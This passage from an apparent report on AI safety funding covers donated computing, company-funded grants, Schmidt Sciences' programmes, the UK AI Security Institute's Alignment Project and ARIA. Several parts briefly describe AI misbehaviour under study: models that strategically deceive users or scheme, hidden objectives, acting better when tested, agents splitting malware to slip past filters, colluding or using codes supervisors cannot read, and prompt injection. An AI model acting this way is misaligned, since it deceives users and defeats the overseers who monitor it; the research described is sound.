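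The value to a researcher can be much lower. Suppose a lab would spend a $500,000 cash grant on $400,000 of salaries and $100,000 of computing. If a company gives it $500,000 of computing instead, the lab gets five times as much computing as it would have bought, but no money to pay people to run the experiments. The gift saves the lab $100,000, and the other $400,000 of computing is probably worth far less to it than the list price.

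Donated computing can also cost the giver less than its stated value. A cloud company that lends out chips it could not otherwise have rented pays for little more than the electricity. Prices also change over five years, so a pledge of fixed hours on a certain chip will probably be worth less once faster chips are available, while a pledge of a fixed dollar value at current prices may give researchers more computing each year.

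Computing can still be a useful gift, because testing agents can take a lot of it and universities often cannot afford enough. A lab that already has salaries covered might prefer Nvidia's offer to a modest cash grant. Companies can also give labs access to unreleased models, which may not be available to buy at any price.

A count of this funding should therefore list in-kind support separately from cash, at the value the giver assigns it. Only the amount that recipients would otherwise have spent on the same thing can be added to the cash total. For Nvidia's pledge, that amount is unknown until labs start using the computing. Mercor's fund has the same problem on a smaller scale, because part of an award can be the time of Mercor's own experts.

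### Can companies pay for independent research?

Company money can bias research even if nobody falsifies a result. A researcher who hopes for another grant may choose a question less awkward for the company, or describe a bad result more gently. The company may also turn down proposals that threaten it, and the public never learns what that research would have found. These risks are greater in AI safety than in many other fields because the companies also control access to the models.

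The choice of topics is another problem. AI companies have an interest in the view that development can continue as long as researchers measure dangerous abilities and companies add safeguards. All 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round fit that view. They study models or people using models, and none examines whether the companies keep their safety promises or whether they should build more capable systems at all. This doesn't prove bias, since the fund was set up for technical research and its tests are also useful to governments. But researchers who wanted to study the companies themselves would have needed other funding.

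The rule about deployed models similarly limited the research. Researchers could often reach these models as ordinary customers, which made them less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but their results would arrive after a company had decided to release the model.

Defenders of company funding can reasonably answer some of this criticism by proposing to keep the companies out of individual grant decisions. An outside administrator can run the process, and independent experts can judge the proposals. If several companies pool their money, no single company can punish a critic by withdrawing a grant. The AI Safety Fund used versions of all three safeguards. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy and promised in its calls for proposals that criticism of its funders would not disqualify an applicant's proposal.

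Some evidence suggests the promise was sincere. The biosecurity call recommended an Apollo Research paper showing that language models could strategically deceive their users, and Apollo later received a grant to build monitors for scheming agents. A company mainly concerned with its image would probably not have drawn attention to that work.

The AI Safety Fund's most important safeguard was its outside administrator, Meridian. When Meridian closed, control passed to the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of company representatives. An unofficial copy of the handover notice lists the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. The Forum then awarded the second round of grants, and it is not clear how much of the reviewing Meridian had finished. People who had applied to an independently run fund therefore received their decisions from the companies'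 trade body, though the companies may never have interfered with a grant.

The other two safeguards were also weaker than they sound. The advisory committee included company experts from the beginning, and when the Forum announced the second round, it mentioned a rigorous review but named no reviewers. Pooling the companies' money protects a researcher who offends one company, but it helps little when all the companies want the same thing, such as lighter regulation. It also gave the fund no lasting income, so the companies could end it without rejecting anyone, by not paying in again.

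It would be better for the funding decisions to be made by a body that is independent of the companies and would still exist if an administrator closed. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project comes closer to this because the AI Security Institute oversees the selection and a separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant, according to Business Today (2026).

Some funders try to avoid the problem. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it invests in for-profit AI companies, it will by default donate its stake to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants cannot affect the value of its investments.

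Independence of this kind matters most when someone has to investigate a company. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents in 2026. But Stan argues that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies listing their shares, presumably because their founders, staff and early investors could then sell shares and donate the proceeds. Such donors have no say over a company's grant programme, but their wealth still depends on the company's value.

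## Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt or his foundation, Schmidt Sciences, gave money to both OpenAI's Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund. The foundation also runs its own safety programme, which mostly funds university research. The programme funded about 48 projects in its first two rounds. In 2026 it offered much larger grants, but by mid-November it had not announced the recipients.

### A small programme in a large foundation

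Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to speed up scientific research. Its five centres cover AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and support for researchers across many fields.

AI safety is a minor interest even within the AI centre. Manifund estimates that the foundation gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025 and that about two of the centre's 11 staff work on it. It describes the wider AI portfolio as more focused on beneficial uses of AI and on making AI more capable. In August 2026, the foundation gave $26 million to researchers who turn climate models into practical action. In October, it gave $10 million to a single research programme on AI and the humanities, about as much as all 27 projects in its first safety round shared.

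The safety figure excludes AI2050, a fellowship programme that sometimes supports safety work and named 28 new fellows in October 2026. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, the nonprofit that also won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, is an earlier fellow. According to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, his team planned to build models with hidden objectives, then develop tools to find and remove them.

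### The first 27 projects

The safety programme announced its first awards in February 2025. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the programme aimed to develop better technical methods for testing language models. The 27 projects shared just over $10 million, an average of roughly $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, offered the researchers computing time, and OpenAI offered access to its models.

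Nearly all the money went to academics. Granted AI's partial copy of the award list includes 25 teams, and researchers at universities or academic institutes led all but two. The exceptions were FAR.AI and Atlas Computing, a nonprofit whose project was about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended.

The winners disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn that humans could lose control of AI, won funding for a guardrail that would check the behaviour of the most capable models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book about what AI can do, won a grant for "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". To engineers, "five nines" means that a system works 99.999% of the time. Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is studying defences against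 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read.

It is hard to tell what the $10 million achieved. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists project titles but not the size of each grant or what the researchers found. As with the Fast Grants, anyone who wants to know the findings has to search for each team's papers.

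### Can we trust a model's written reasoning?

The second round was about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They use extra computing power while answering a question (at "inference time") instead of only during training. The steps could help with safety because a person or another model can read them and notice a bad plan, but only if the steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

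Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) invited researchers to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity that this paradigm had created. Applicants first sent a proposal of up to 500 words, and the foundation then invited some of them to write a full one. The short first stage was sensible because it saved applicants with weaker ideas from writing a full proposal. Grants were up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months of work. Policy and regulation were out of scope.

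The foundation wanted teams that could start in the third quarter of 2025, but universities were still announcing awards in March and April 2026. Manifund counts 21 projects, while the foundation's list has 20 titles. The foundation has not published the total amount awarded. If all 21 projects received the maximum of $500,000, the total would be $10.5 million, but it is probably lower because at least one grant was for $300,000.

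Schmidt Sciences awarded a grant to Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington. Caliskan is investigating when, why and how language models do something similar to human motivated reasoning, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). In motivated reasoning, people start from the conclusion they want and then look for arguments to support it. A model that does this could produce a persuasive chain of thought for an answer it would have given anyway.

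Vasilis Syrgkanis at Stanford and Andrew Ilyas at Carnegie Mellon are working on the closely related problem of making models' explanations match the way the models arrive at their answers (Stanford MS&E, *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*).

Atlas Wang's team at the University of Texas at Austin is studying "unlearning", which means making a trained model forget information such as private data or dangerous instructions. A model can seem to have forgotten a fact because its answers no longer include it, but still write that fact in its reasoning. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* calls this the "unlearning gap", and Wang hopes to close it by removing unsafe content from the reasoning too.

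These three announcements describe aims. It is too early to expect much more, because a 12-month project that began in early 2026 would finish in 2027.

### The 2026 call on trustworthy AI

By 2026 Schmidt Sciences had renamed its programme the Science of Trustworthy AI and was offering much more money per project. It invited proposals for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million and sometimes more, over one to three years. One $5 million grant would equal half of the first round. The foundation said it was most interested in the larger projects, preferred collaborations between several labs, and gave priority to large projects that would be the lead researcher's main focus.

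The first of the call's three aims is to understand and forecast misalignment, especially why models that behave well in training pursue the wrong goal when conditions change. Suppose developers train a model to be helpful by rewarding answers that users like. The model might learn to seek approval instead of helping. The two goals usually lead to the same answer in training, so nobody notices, but they lead to different answers when a user is wrong and would rather not hear it. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find ways to distinguish a mislearned goal from an ordinary mistake, and warning signs that appear before a model is in use.

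The second aim is to build better tests and remedies. A good safety test has to measure the property it claims to measure, predict how a model will behave in real use, and still work after developers start training their models to pass it. Many current tests fail at least one of these requirements. For example, a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The foundation warned applicants that it would probably reject new benchmarks without a good argument for their validity. It also wants remedies that change what a model has learned, because a model can learn to say the right things while its underlying goal stays the same.

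The third aim is scalable oversight, which was also a priority of the Fast Grants. For example, two models might debate in front of a weaker judge, or a model might break a hard problem into pieces that people can check. Most work on these methods has been theoretical, and the foundation wants experiments that show when they fail. This aim also covers risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

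### A pilot on deceptive models

A separate call, which closed in late May 2026, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability research on deception. Schmidt Sciences defined deceptive behaviour as cases in which a model's words or actions conflict with its own internal representation of the truth. This definition excludes wrong answers that a model gives because it lacks the correct information.

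One way to look for such contradictions is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity while it produces statements researchers already know to be honest or dishonest. The probe may then be able to flag dishonesty in new cases. But no probe yet works on every kind of deception, and it's hard to be sure what a model "knows". The foundation also asked for ways to steer a model towards the truth by changing its internal activity.

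Schmidt Sciences' most demanding condition was that the new tools had to outperform methods that don't look inside the model. Interpretability researchers have often produced interesting descriptions of a model's internals without showing that these help make the model safer. A probe for detecting lies isn't worth building if simply questioning the model catches as many. The foundation also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary training beats interpretability-based methods.

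Schmidt Sciences described the call as a pilot that could lead to a "significantly larger investment" if researchers made real progress. By November, its interpretability page no longer mentioned future funding, according to Manifund. The page instead described a competition, run with David Bau at Northeastern University, in which some teams attack and others defend.

### The multi-agent safety fund

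In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research, in a call for research proposals on the safety of many interacting AI agents. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) put the total funding at up to $10 million. Researchers could apply in one of two funding ranges, up to $300,000 or $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*.

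Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but companies are starting to deploy agents that interact with other companies' agents. Agents that are each safe alone could be dangerous together. For example, a filter may stop any single agent from writing a complete piece of malware but not stop several agents from each writing a part that looks harmless. Agents could also collude on prices or develop a private code their human supervisors can't read.

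Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four areas. The most urgent is building realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, because researchers can't easily compare results without them. A second area is how groups of agents behave, including whether a group can acquire abilities or something like goals that none of its members has.

The call also covers the infrastructure that agents use to identify and trust one another. Reputation systems designed for people may not work for software, since a banned agent can come back as a copy under another name. Finally, the funders want ways to supervise agents already in use. These could include tools that trace a failure to the agent responsible, or "circuit breakers" that slow all the agents when a network becomes unstable.

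The fund probably combines outside money with EA-rooted money. ARIA, Google and Schmidt Sciences are outside funders, while the Cooperative AI Foundation is the partner closest to effective altruism. Its subject, cooperation between advanced AI systems, is also one of the few priorities of Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit with roots in the movement. The partners have not published what each contributed or where the Cooperative AI Foundation's share came from, so a careful count should give two totals, one treating that share as outside money and one treating it as EA-rooted. The share can't be more than a fraction of $10 million.

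The Cooperative AI Foundation's influence on the research may be larger than its share of the money. The call builds on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so a partner that pays little can still help choose the questions. The same is true of Google, which has two arms in the partnership and where Schmidt made his fortune.

### Who can't use this money

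The programme suits a professor who needs money for students and computing, but it is much less useful to an independent nonprofit that has to cover its own running costs. Nonprofit research groups can apply, but they have to propose a specific project, and indirect costs, such as rent and administration, may not exceed 10%, or about $50,000 of a $500,000 grant. In 2025, by contrast, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million in general support over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety.

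Universities also dislike low limits on indirect costs, but they have other income to cover the gap. The limit probably directs more of each dollar to research, but it also means another funder has to support the nonprofits between projects. For many of them, that funder has roots in effective altruism.

Policy groups are less likely to qualify for funding. Schmidt Sciences excluded policy research from its 2025 call, and ruled out lobbying and other political activity in its interpretability call. A researcher can use its money to show that a safety test is unreliable, but not to campaign for a law requiring a better one.

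### Late awards and a missing leader

Belinsky, who led the safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Proposals for the trustworthy AI and interpretability calls had come in about two months earlier, and the multi-agent call was still open. On 1 November, Schmidt Sciences' website still listed no successor, and its job advertisements referred to an unnamed "Director of the AI Institute".

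The foundation had said that decisions on the first two calls would come in the summer and a decision on the multi-agent call in the autumn, but by 1 November it had announced no winners from any of them. In mid-November, the latest AI news on its homepage covered the humanities award, the AI2050 fellows and an Anthropic programme for science, but no safety awards.

Some of the 2026 winners may already know they have won. In the inference-time round, universities announced their own awards, and Schmidt Sciences never published a total. The delay may have little to do with Belinsky's departure. About two people were handling three calls in one year, with grants up to ten times larger than the previous maximum, and reviewing a $5 million proposal properly takes time. Whatever the cause, Manifund's estimate of $20 million for the foundation's safety giving in 2026 rests mostly on grants that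 nobody has announced.

Schmidt Sciences had no open call for AI safety proposals on 1 November. It was accepting applications for up to three fellows in residence for 2027, at $160,000. Trustworthy AI and interpretability were among the fellowship's several priority subjects.

### Do shared advisers mean a shared agenda?

The programme's advisory board has five members. Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford, Yonadav Shavit has worked at OpenAI, and Mark Greaves is a vice president of Schmidt Sciences. JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF, the pooled fund whose donors are not public. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Coefficient Giving, is the board's clearest link to effective altruism.

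Other evidence suggests the foundation is close to the movement. Someone posted the full trustworthy AI call on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, and effective altruism's opportunities board advertised it as *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The foundation's research agenda cites work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, on keeping control of models that might be acting against their users. It also cites Paul Christiano's work on getting models to truthfully report information they contain. People in or near effective altruism worked on these problems when few others did, and the foundation now offers professors millions of dollars to study them.

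But we would expect that if those problems were real and the foundation had simply read the literature. The agenda also draws on control engineering, the economics of contracts and mainstream machine learning. Many of the first 27 projects would look normal at any computer science conference, with subjects such as privacy, prompt injection and benchmark contamination. According to the calls, which do not mention the advisory board, staff and outside reviewers evaluate the proposals.

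Funders in a field with few experts also often share advisers, and a new funder that avoided advisers with ties to other funders would have trouble finding good advice. Bengio and Zico Kolter both won first-round grants and advise the British government's Alignment Project, which Schmidt Sciences (2025) supports. Kolter is also on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zhang's fund later joined the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI, the government institute that leads it.

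Cotra's and Zhang's seats are therefore better evidence of shared expertise than of a shared agenda. The board would be more worrying if most of its members came from EA-rooted funders, or if it chose the grantees itself. The research topics do overlap, but mainly because they draw on a common literature, and the overlap would remain if both of them resigned. It also doesn't affect where the money comes from. If every effective altruist stopped giving, the Schmidts could still pay for all 48 projects, although some of the nonprofits involved might lose their offices.

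## Grants from the UK AI Security Institute

Schmidt Sciences is also one of 16 backers of the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute. The fund is worth about $36 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, nearly four times what the AI Safety Fund granted in its two rounds. The institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026, then said it was unlikely to run one that year. Its two earlier grant programmes have also closed, although the institute's own budget keeps growing.

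### A government laboratory that also gives grants

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute tests the most powerful AI models, often before their release. Its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, the minister Clark (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had over a hundred technical experts by October 2026.

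The institute is part of the government, so ministers can move it or change its work. For most of its existence, it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new Labour government disbanded that department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder and a partner in the institute's grants, went to a different department.

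The institute got its present name in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained that "security" better described its focus on serious dangers, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He also set up a team in the institute to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

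The institute still funds alignment research under its new name. Kyle also wrote that some risks could come from the models themselves, without any malicious user. Five months later, the institute launched its largest grant programme, which funds research on those risks.

The government set aside £240 million for the institute in its June 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If that covers three years, like the other digital funding in the review, it comes to about £80 million a year. The institute's three grant programmes since 2024 total around £36 million, part of which came from other backers.

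The institute mainly does its own research. Its staff publish findings that outside researchers can use, but publishing them doesn't fund those researchers' work. In a count of safety funding, most of the institute's £240 million should be grouped with spending on the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only its grants are comparable to those of Schmidt Sciences or Coefficient Giving.

### Two programmes of small grants

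The institute announced its first programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. "Systemic" risks come from how a society uses AI, for example when many banks or hospitals rely on the same model. Tests of the model alone may not reveal these risks. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* notice, the institute and UKRI expected to make around 20 exploratory grants and would later invite larger proposals.

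The grants were for up to £200,000 over 12 months, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. The institute chose 20 projects. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, puts the total at about £4 million, so nearly every project would have received the maximum. The lead researcher had to be in Britain but could have partners abroad. Subjects included AI-generated misinformation, the protection of critical infrastructure and the ways people interact with AI models. Some of this work would fall outside a strict count of AI safety research, because a valuable study of misinformation may have little to do with misaligned or dangerous AI.

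In March 2026, almost two years after the Seoul summit, Cummings said the larger second phase was still planned. It does not seem to have opened.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. The subjects were closer to the core of AI safety and included preventing misuse and maintaining human oversight of autonomous systems. The UK government promised in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* to announce successful projects within 12 weeks and to give priority to work that would not happen without the grant. Effective altruists apply the same test to their own grants, but public research funders have also applied it for decades.

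The AI Security Institute originally planned to pay Challenge Fund grantees only when their projects ended, so a small nonprofit would have needed enough savings to pay its researchers until then. After complaints, the institute switched to monthly payments in arrears and published clearer guidance on costs. It had received over a hundred applications by then, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

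The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's notice service. Granted AI reports that the institute has finished reviewing the first applications, but the institute does not appear to have published a list of recipients. It is therefore unclear how much of the committed £5 million researchers have received.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

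The institute opened the Alignment Project, with over £15 million, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the largest were five times the maximum in either earlier programme. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, with extra terms for companies. People without an organisation could not apply, so the project could not replace the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals.

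*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, sets out two main questions: how developers can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how they can design systems that do not try. Redwood Research works on the first question, and its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the Alignment Project's seven expert advisers.

Applicants began with an expression of interest, which described the problem and their solution in up to 500 words, their planned results in up to 500 and their budget in up to 200, and listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. The institute judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It planned to make its first decisions one week after the 10 September deadline, which would have been very fast given that it received more than 800 applications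 from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 applicants and gave each a "research sponsor" from its own staff. Under the guidance, each pair had four weeks to turn the initial idea into a full proposal. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, applicants used this time to refine their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would reduce risk. Outside reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Under the rules, sponsors could not sit on the panel that judged the proposals, since they would probably favour the ones they had helped improve.

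This pairing is the most unusual part of the project. An economist who has never worked on AI may have a useful idea but not know which version of it would matter for a real model. An expert can tell her in an afternoon what might otherwise take a year to learn. Sponsors also stay in touch with some projects after the award. OpenAI promised its Fast Grants winners contact with its researchers too, but only after it had chosen them, so the researchers couldn't help fix a promising proposal with a bad plan before it was rejected.

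Pairing applicants with sponsors takes a lot of staff time, and it gives the institute more influence over the research than an ordinary funder has. A sponsor can steer an applicant towards the institute's view of the problem, perhaps without either of them noticing. But for an applicant with no contacts in the field, the advice is probably worth the loss of independence.

Sixty projects won funding, about 7% of applications but 59% of the shortlist, so most rejections came before applicants had spent much time. The winners worked in eight countries, compared with 42 among the applicants. If all £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

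Decisions were due by 19 November 2025, and the institute published its list on 19 February 2026, about five months after the application deadline. Applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited roughly twice as long.

Grantees can spend the money on salaries and running costs as well as research expenses, and some also receive computing time. This makes these grants more useful to a nonprofit than Schmidt Sciences' grants, which limit indirect costs to 10%. But every grant is for a particular project, and the institute pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones. It considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases.

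### From economics to a "Scientist AI"

The grant winners include people who would not have been considered alignment researchers a few years ago, such as Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, economists who study mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people with their own interests to a good outcome, as a well-designed auction leads bidders to reveal what they are willing to pay. Information design is the study of what each participant should know.

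Their project applies both to AI systems. One part models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another concerns developers' ability to decide what an AI system remembers. For example, an inspector could interview a system twice, without letting it remember the first interview, and compare its answers. Economists have had little reason to study such arrangements, because they are impossible with people.

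LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building what it calls a Scientist AI. Language models learn from web pages that mix facts with opinions, jokes and lies. LawZero wants to track where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can learn that someone made a claim without treating the claim as true. The system has one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone.

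The economists' project may fail if their results apply only to idealised agents that real language models do not resemble. LawZero's may fail if its system is not useful enough for people to choose it over an ordinary agent, or if the written messages from the system's two parts do not reflect what those parts are computing. Schmidt Sciences' second round of grants focused on the same problem with written reasoning.

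Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and his own organisation, LawZero, received an award, which raises a question about conflicts of interest. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, and there is no evidence that Bengio had any part in LawZero's award. It would still be good practice for the institute to publish how it handled LawZero's application.

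The board's other members may help explain the project's emphasis on theory. Two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, say they support the project because they want "provable guarantees" of alignment, meaning mathematical proofs that a method works under stated conditions. It makes sense for a government to fund this research because few companies would wait for it.

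### Who put up the £27 million?

The project started with over £15 million, and by February 2026 new and existing backers had added £12 million. The table lists all 16 backers by class.

| Class | Backers at the launch in July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public research bodies | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UKRI, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
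| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropy outside EA | Schmidt Sciences | Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Unclear | Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), Sympatico Ventures |

None of the 16 clearly has roots in effective altruism. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are both absent, which is striking for a fund of this size because they have long dominated the field. Halcyon and AISTOF are unclear cases for the reasons given earlier. Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures are investment funds, and little seems to be public about whose money they invest. Renaissance Philanthropy mostly directs other donors' money.

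The institute's announcement gives an amount for only one contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million that arrived after the launch. Readers therefore can't calculate from the announcement how much British taxpayers or the four unclear funders paid. The total may also include things other than grants. Amazon Web Services supplies computing, and the institute lists venture capital as a kind of support it offers, so some of the investors' money may buy shares in start-ups.

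A sum of safety funding could also count this money twice, because Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and the companies may already include their contributions in their own annual totals.

OpenAI has said that its gift does not affect which projects are chosen. This is plausible because the institute had planned to finish choosing three months before the gift became public. But a funder could still have had influence, because the rules allowed each member of the coalition to score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said only that the gift complemented the company's internal alignment work and would support independent teams.

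OpenAI's gift probably increased the number of grants awarded, even if nobody at OpenAI read any applications. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's gift for another 12.

A more serious concern is that the institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic while also asking both companies for money. The conflict is mild because the gifts pay outside researchers, not the institute's own testers. It would be worse if the institute could not run a grant programme without the companies, because it would then have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

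### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the institute said that applications for the next round would open "this summer", as did the government's press release. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now states that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run further academic grant programmes.

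The notice gives no reason. The money may have run out. In February the institute described £27 million as the total available, but according to the later page, the first round alone awarded over £27 million. If both figures are right, the backers would have had to give more money before a second round could start. Another possible reason is the change of government in July, just when the round was due to open, which moved the institute to a new department and separated it from UKRI. Both explanations could be true, but neither is confirmed.

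The 41 shortlisted applicants whom the institute rejected lost more than others, because they had spent weeks developing proposals with its staff. Many of those proposals were presumably good and would naturally have gone to a second round. Each applicant now has to find another funder or abandon the work. The phrase "academic grant programmes" may also mean that nonprofits and companies will find it harder to get funding, though it could just be loose wording.

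### Another £120 million for the institute

On 24 October 2026, a few days before the annual Budget, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to alarm over recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million as money for testing new AI systems, for research and for developing technical standards. The sum is half of the institute's £240 million from the 2025 spending review, but the annual increase is unclear because the description gives no period. If the institute spent the money over three years, it would add £40 million a year. The description also does not mention grants. Some of the research could take place at universities, but it would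 be a mistake to count any of the money as grants until the institute announces a programme.

In the rest of the package, the government is giving £165 million to a national biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is in-kind support like the computing that Nvidia pledged to British researchers that month. A £25 million challenge fund will support British companies and researchers working on AI and cyber security. Academics who study why models learn the wrong goals could apply for little of this money.

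### How permanent is public money?

A government does not depend on one company's share price, as the OpenAI Foundation does, and it can't suddenly go bankrupt as FTX did. The institute also has support from both main parties, which few public bodies achieve so quickly. The Conservatives founded it, Labour gave it £240 million, and a second Labour prime minister has promised more. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, Burnham credited Sunak with establishing the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by committee member Byrne (2026).

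This is good evidence that the institute will survive, but much weaker evidence that its grants will continue. The institute has opened three programmes in about two years, and none has yet had a confirmed second round. A research group can use a one-year grant to finish a paper, but it can't hire permanent staff in the hope that the next programme will exist, cover the same subject and accept the same kind of applicant. EA-rooted funders have been more useful for hiring of this kind. The Long-Term Future Fund has taken applications for years, and Coefficient Giving sometimes gives an organisation several years of general support.

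Reorganisations take time even when ministers approve of the work. When the government abolished the institute's old department, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that a new one takes a year to settle, which he called "an eternity in AI". The government answered that the institute would now be close to the prime minister and that the AI minister would attend Cabinet. Both may help the institute get decisions quickly, but being close to the prime minister also leaves it more exposed to the next one's priorities. The institute can also lose people, as it did when its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, moved to another organisation, Resolution.

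The institute's longer-term funding is undecided. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) defers the government's wider plans to a forthcoming ten-year plan and the next spending review. If ministers need savings at that point, they may find it easier to cut grants than to dismiss the staff who test models for them.

The remit can also change quickly. Kyle announced the new name in a speech at a security conference, and in October 2026 Narayan gave the institute a significant role in technical standards. Neither change was hostile to alignment research, and the political case for it has become stronger. On 29 November the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read that passage to the committee, then set out four principles,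 the first of which was human control of AI at every level.

His third principle was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. That is a job for the institute's own staff, so if the government funds this work first, Britain could spend far more on AI safety and still offer outside researchers less money than it did in 2025.

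## ARIA and other public research agencies

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds research that may well fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. At the launch of its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA (2024) promised £59 million (about $79 million) over four years for work on mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within safe limits. This is more than twice the £27 million that the AI Security Institute spread over 60 projects. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call.

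ARIA has since cancelled one of the programme's three parts, redirected another towards cybersecurity and replaced the director. In the United States, Canada and the European Union, public funding for safety research is newer or harder to separate from other spending.

### What a programme director controls

Parliament set up ARIA through a 2022 law that requires it to take big risks. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports 86 staff and 15 programmes, on subjects from brain implants to protection against respiratory viruses. The agency spent £152.3 million that year, five times as much as the year before.

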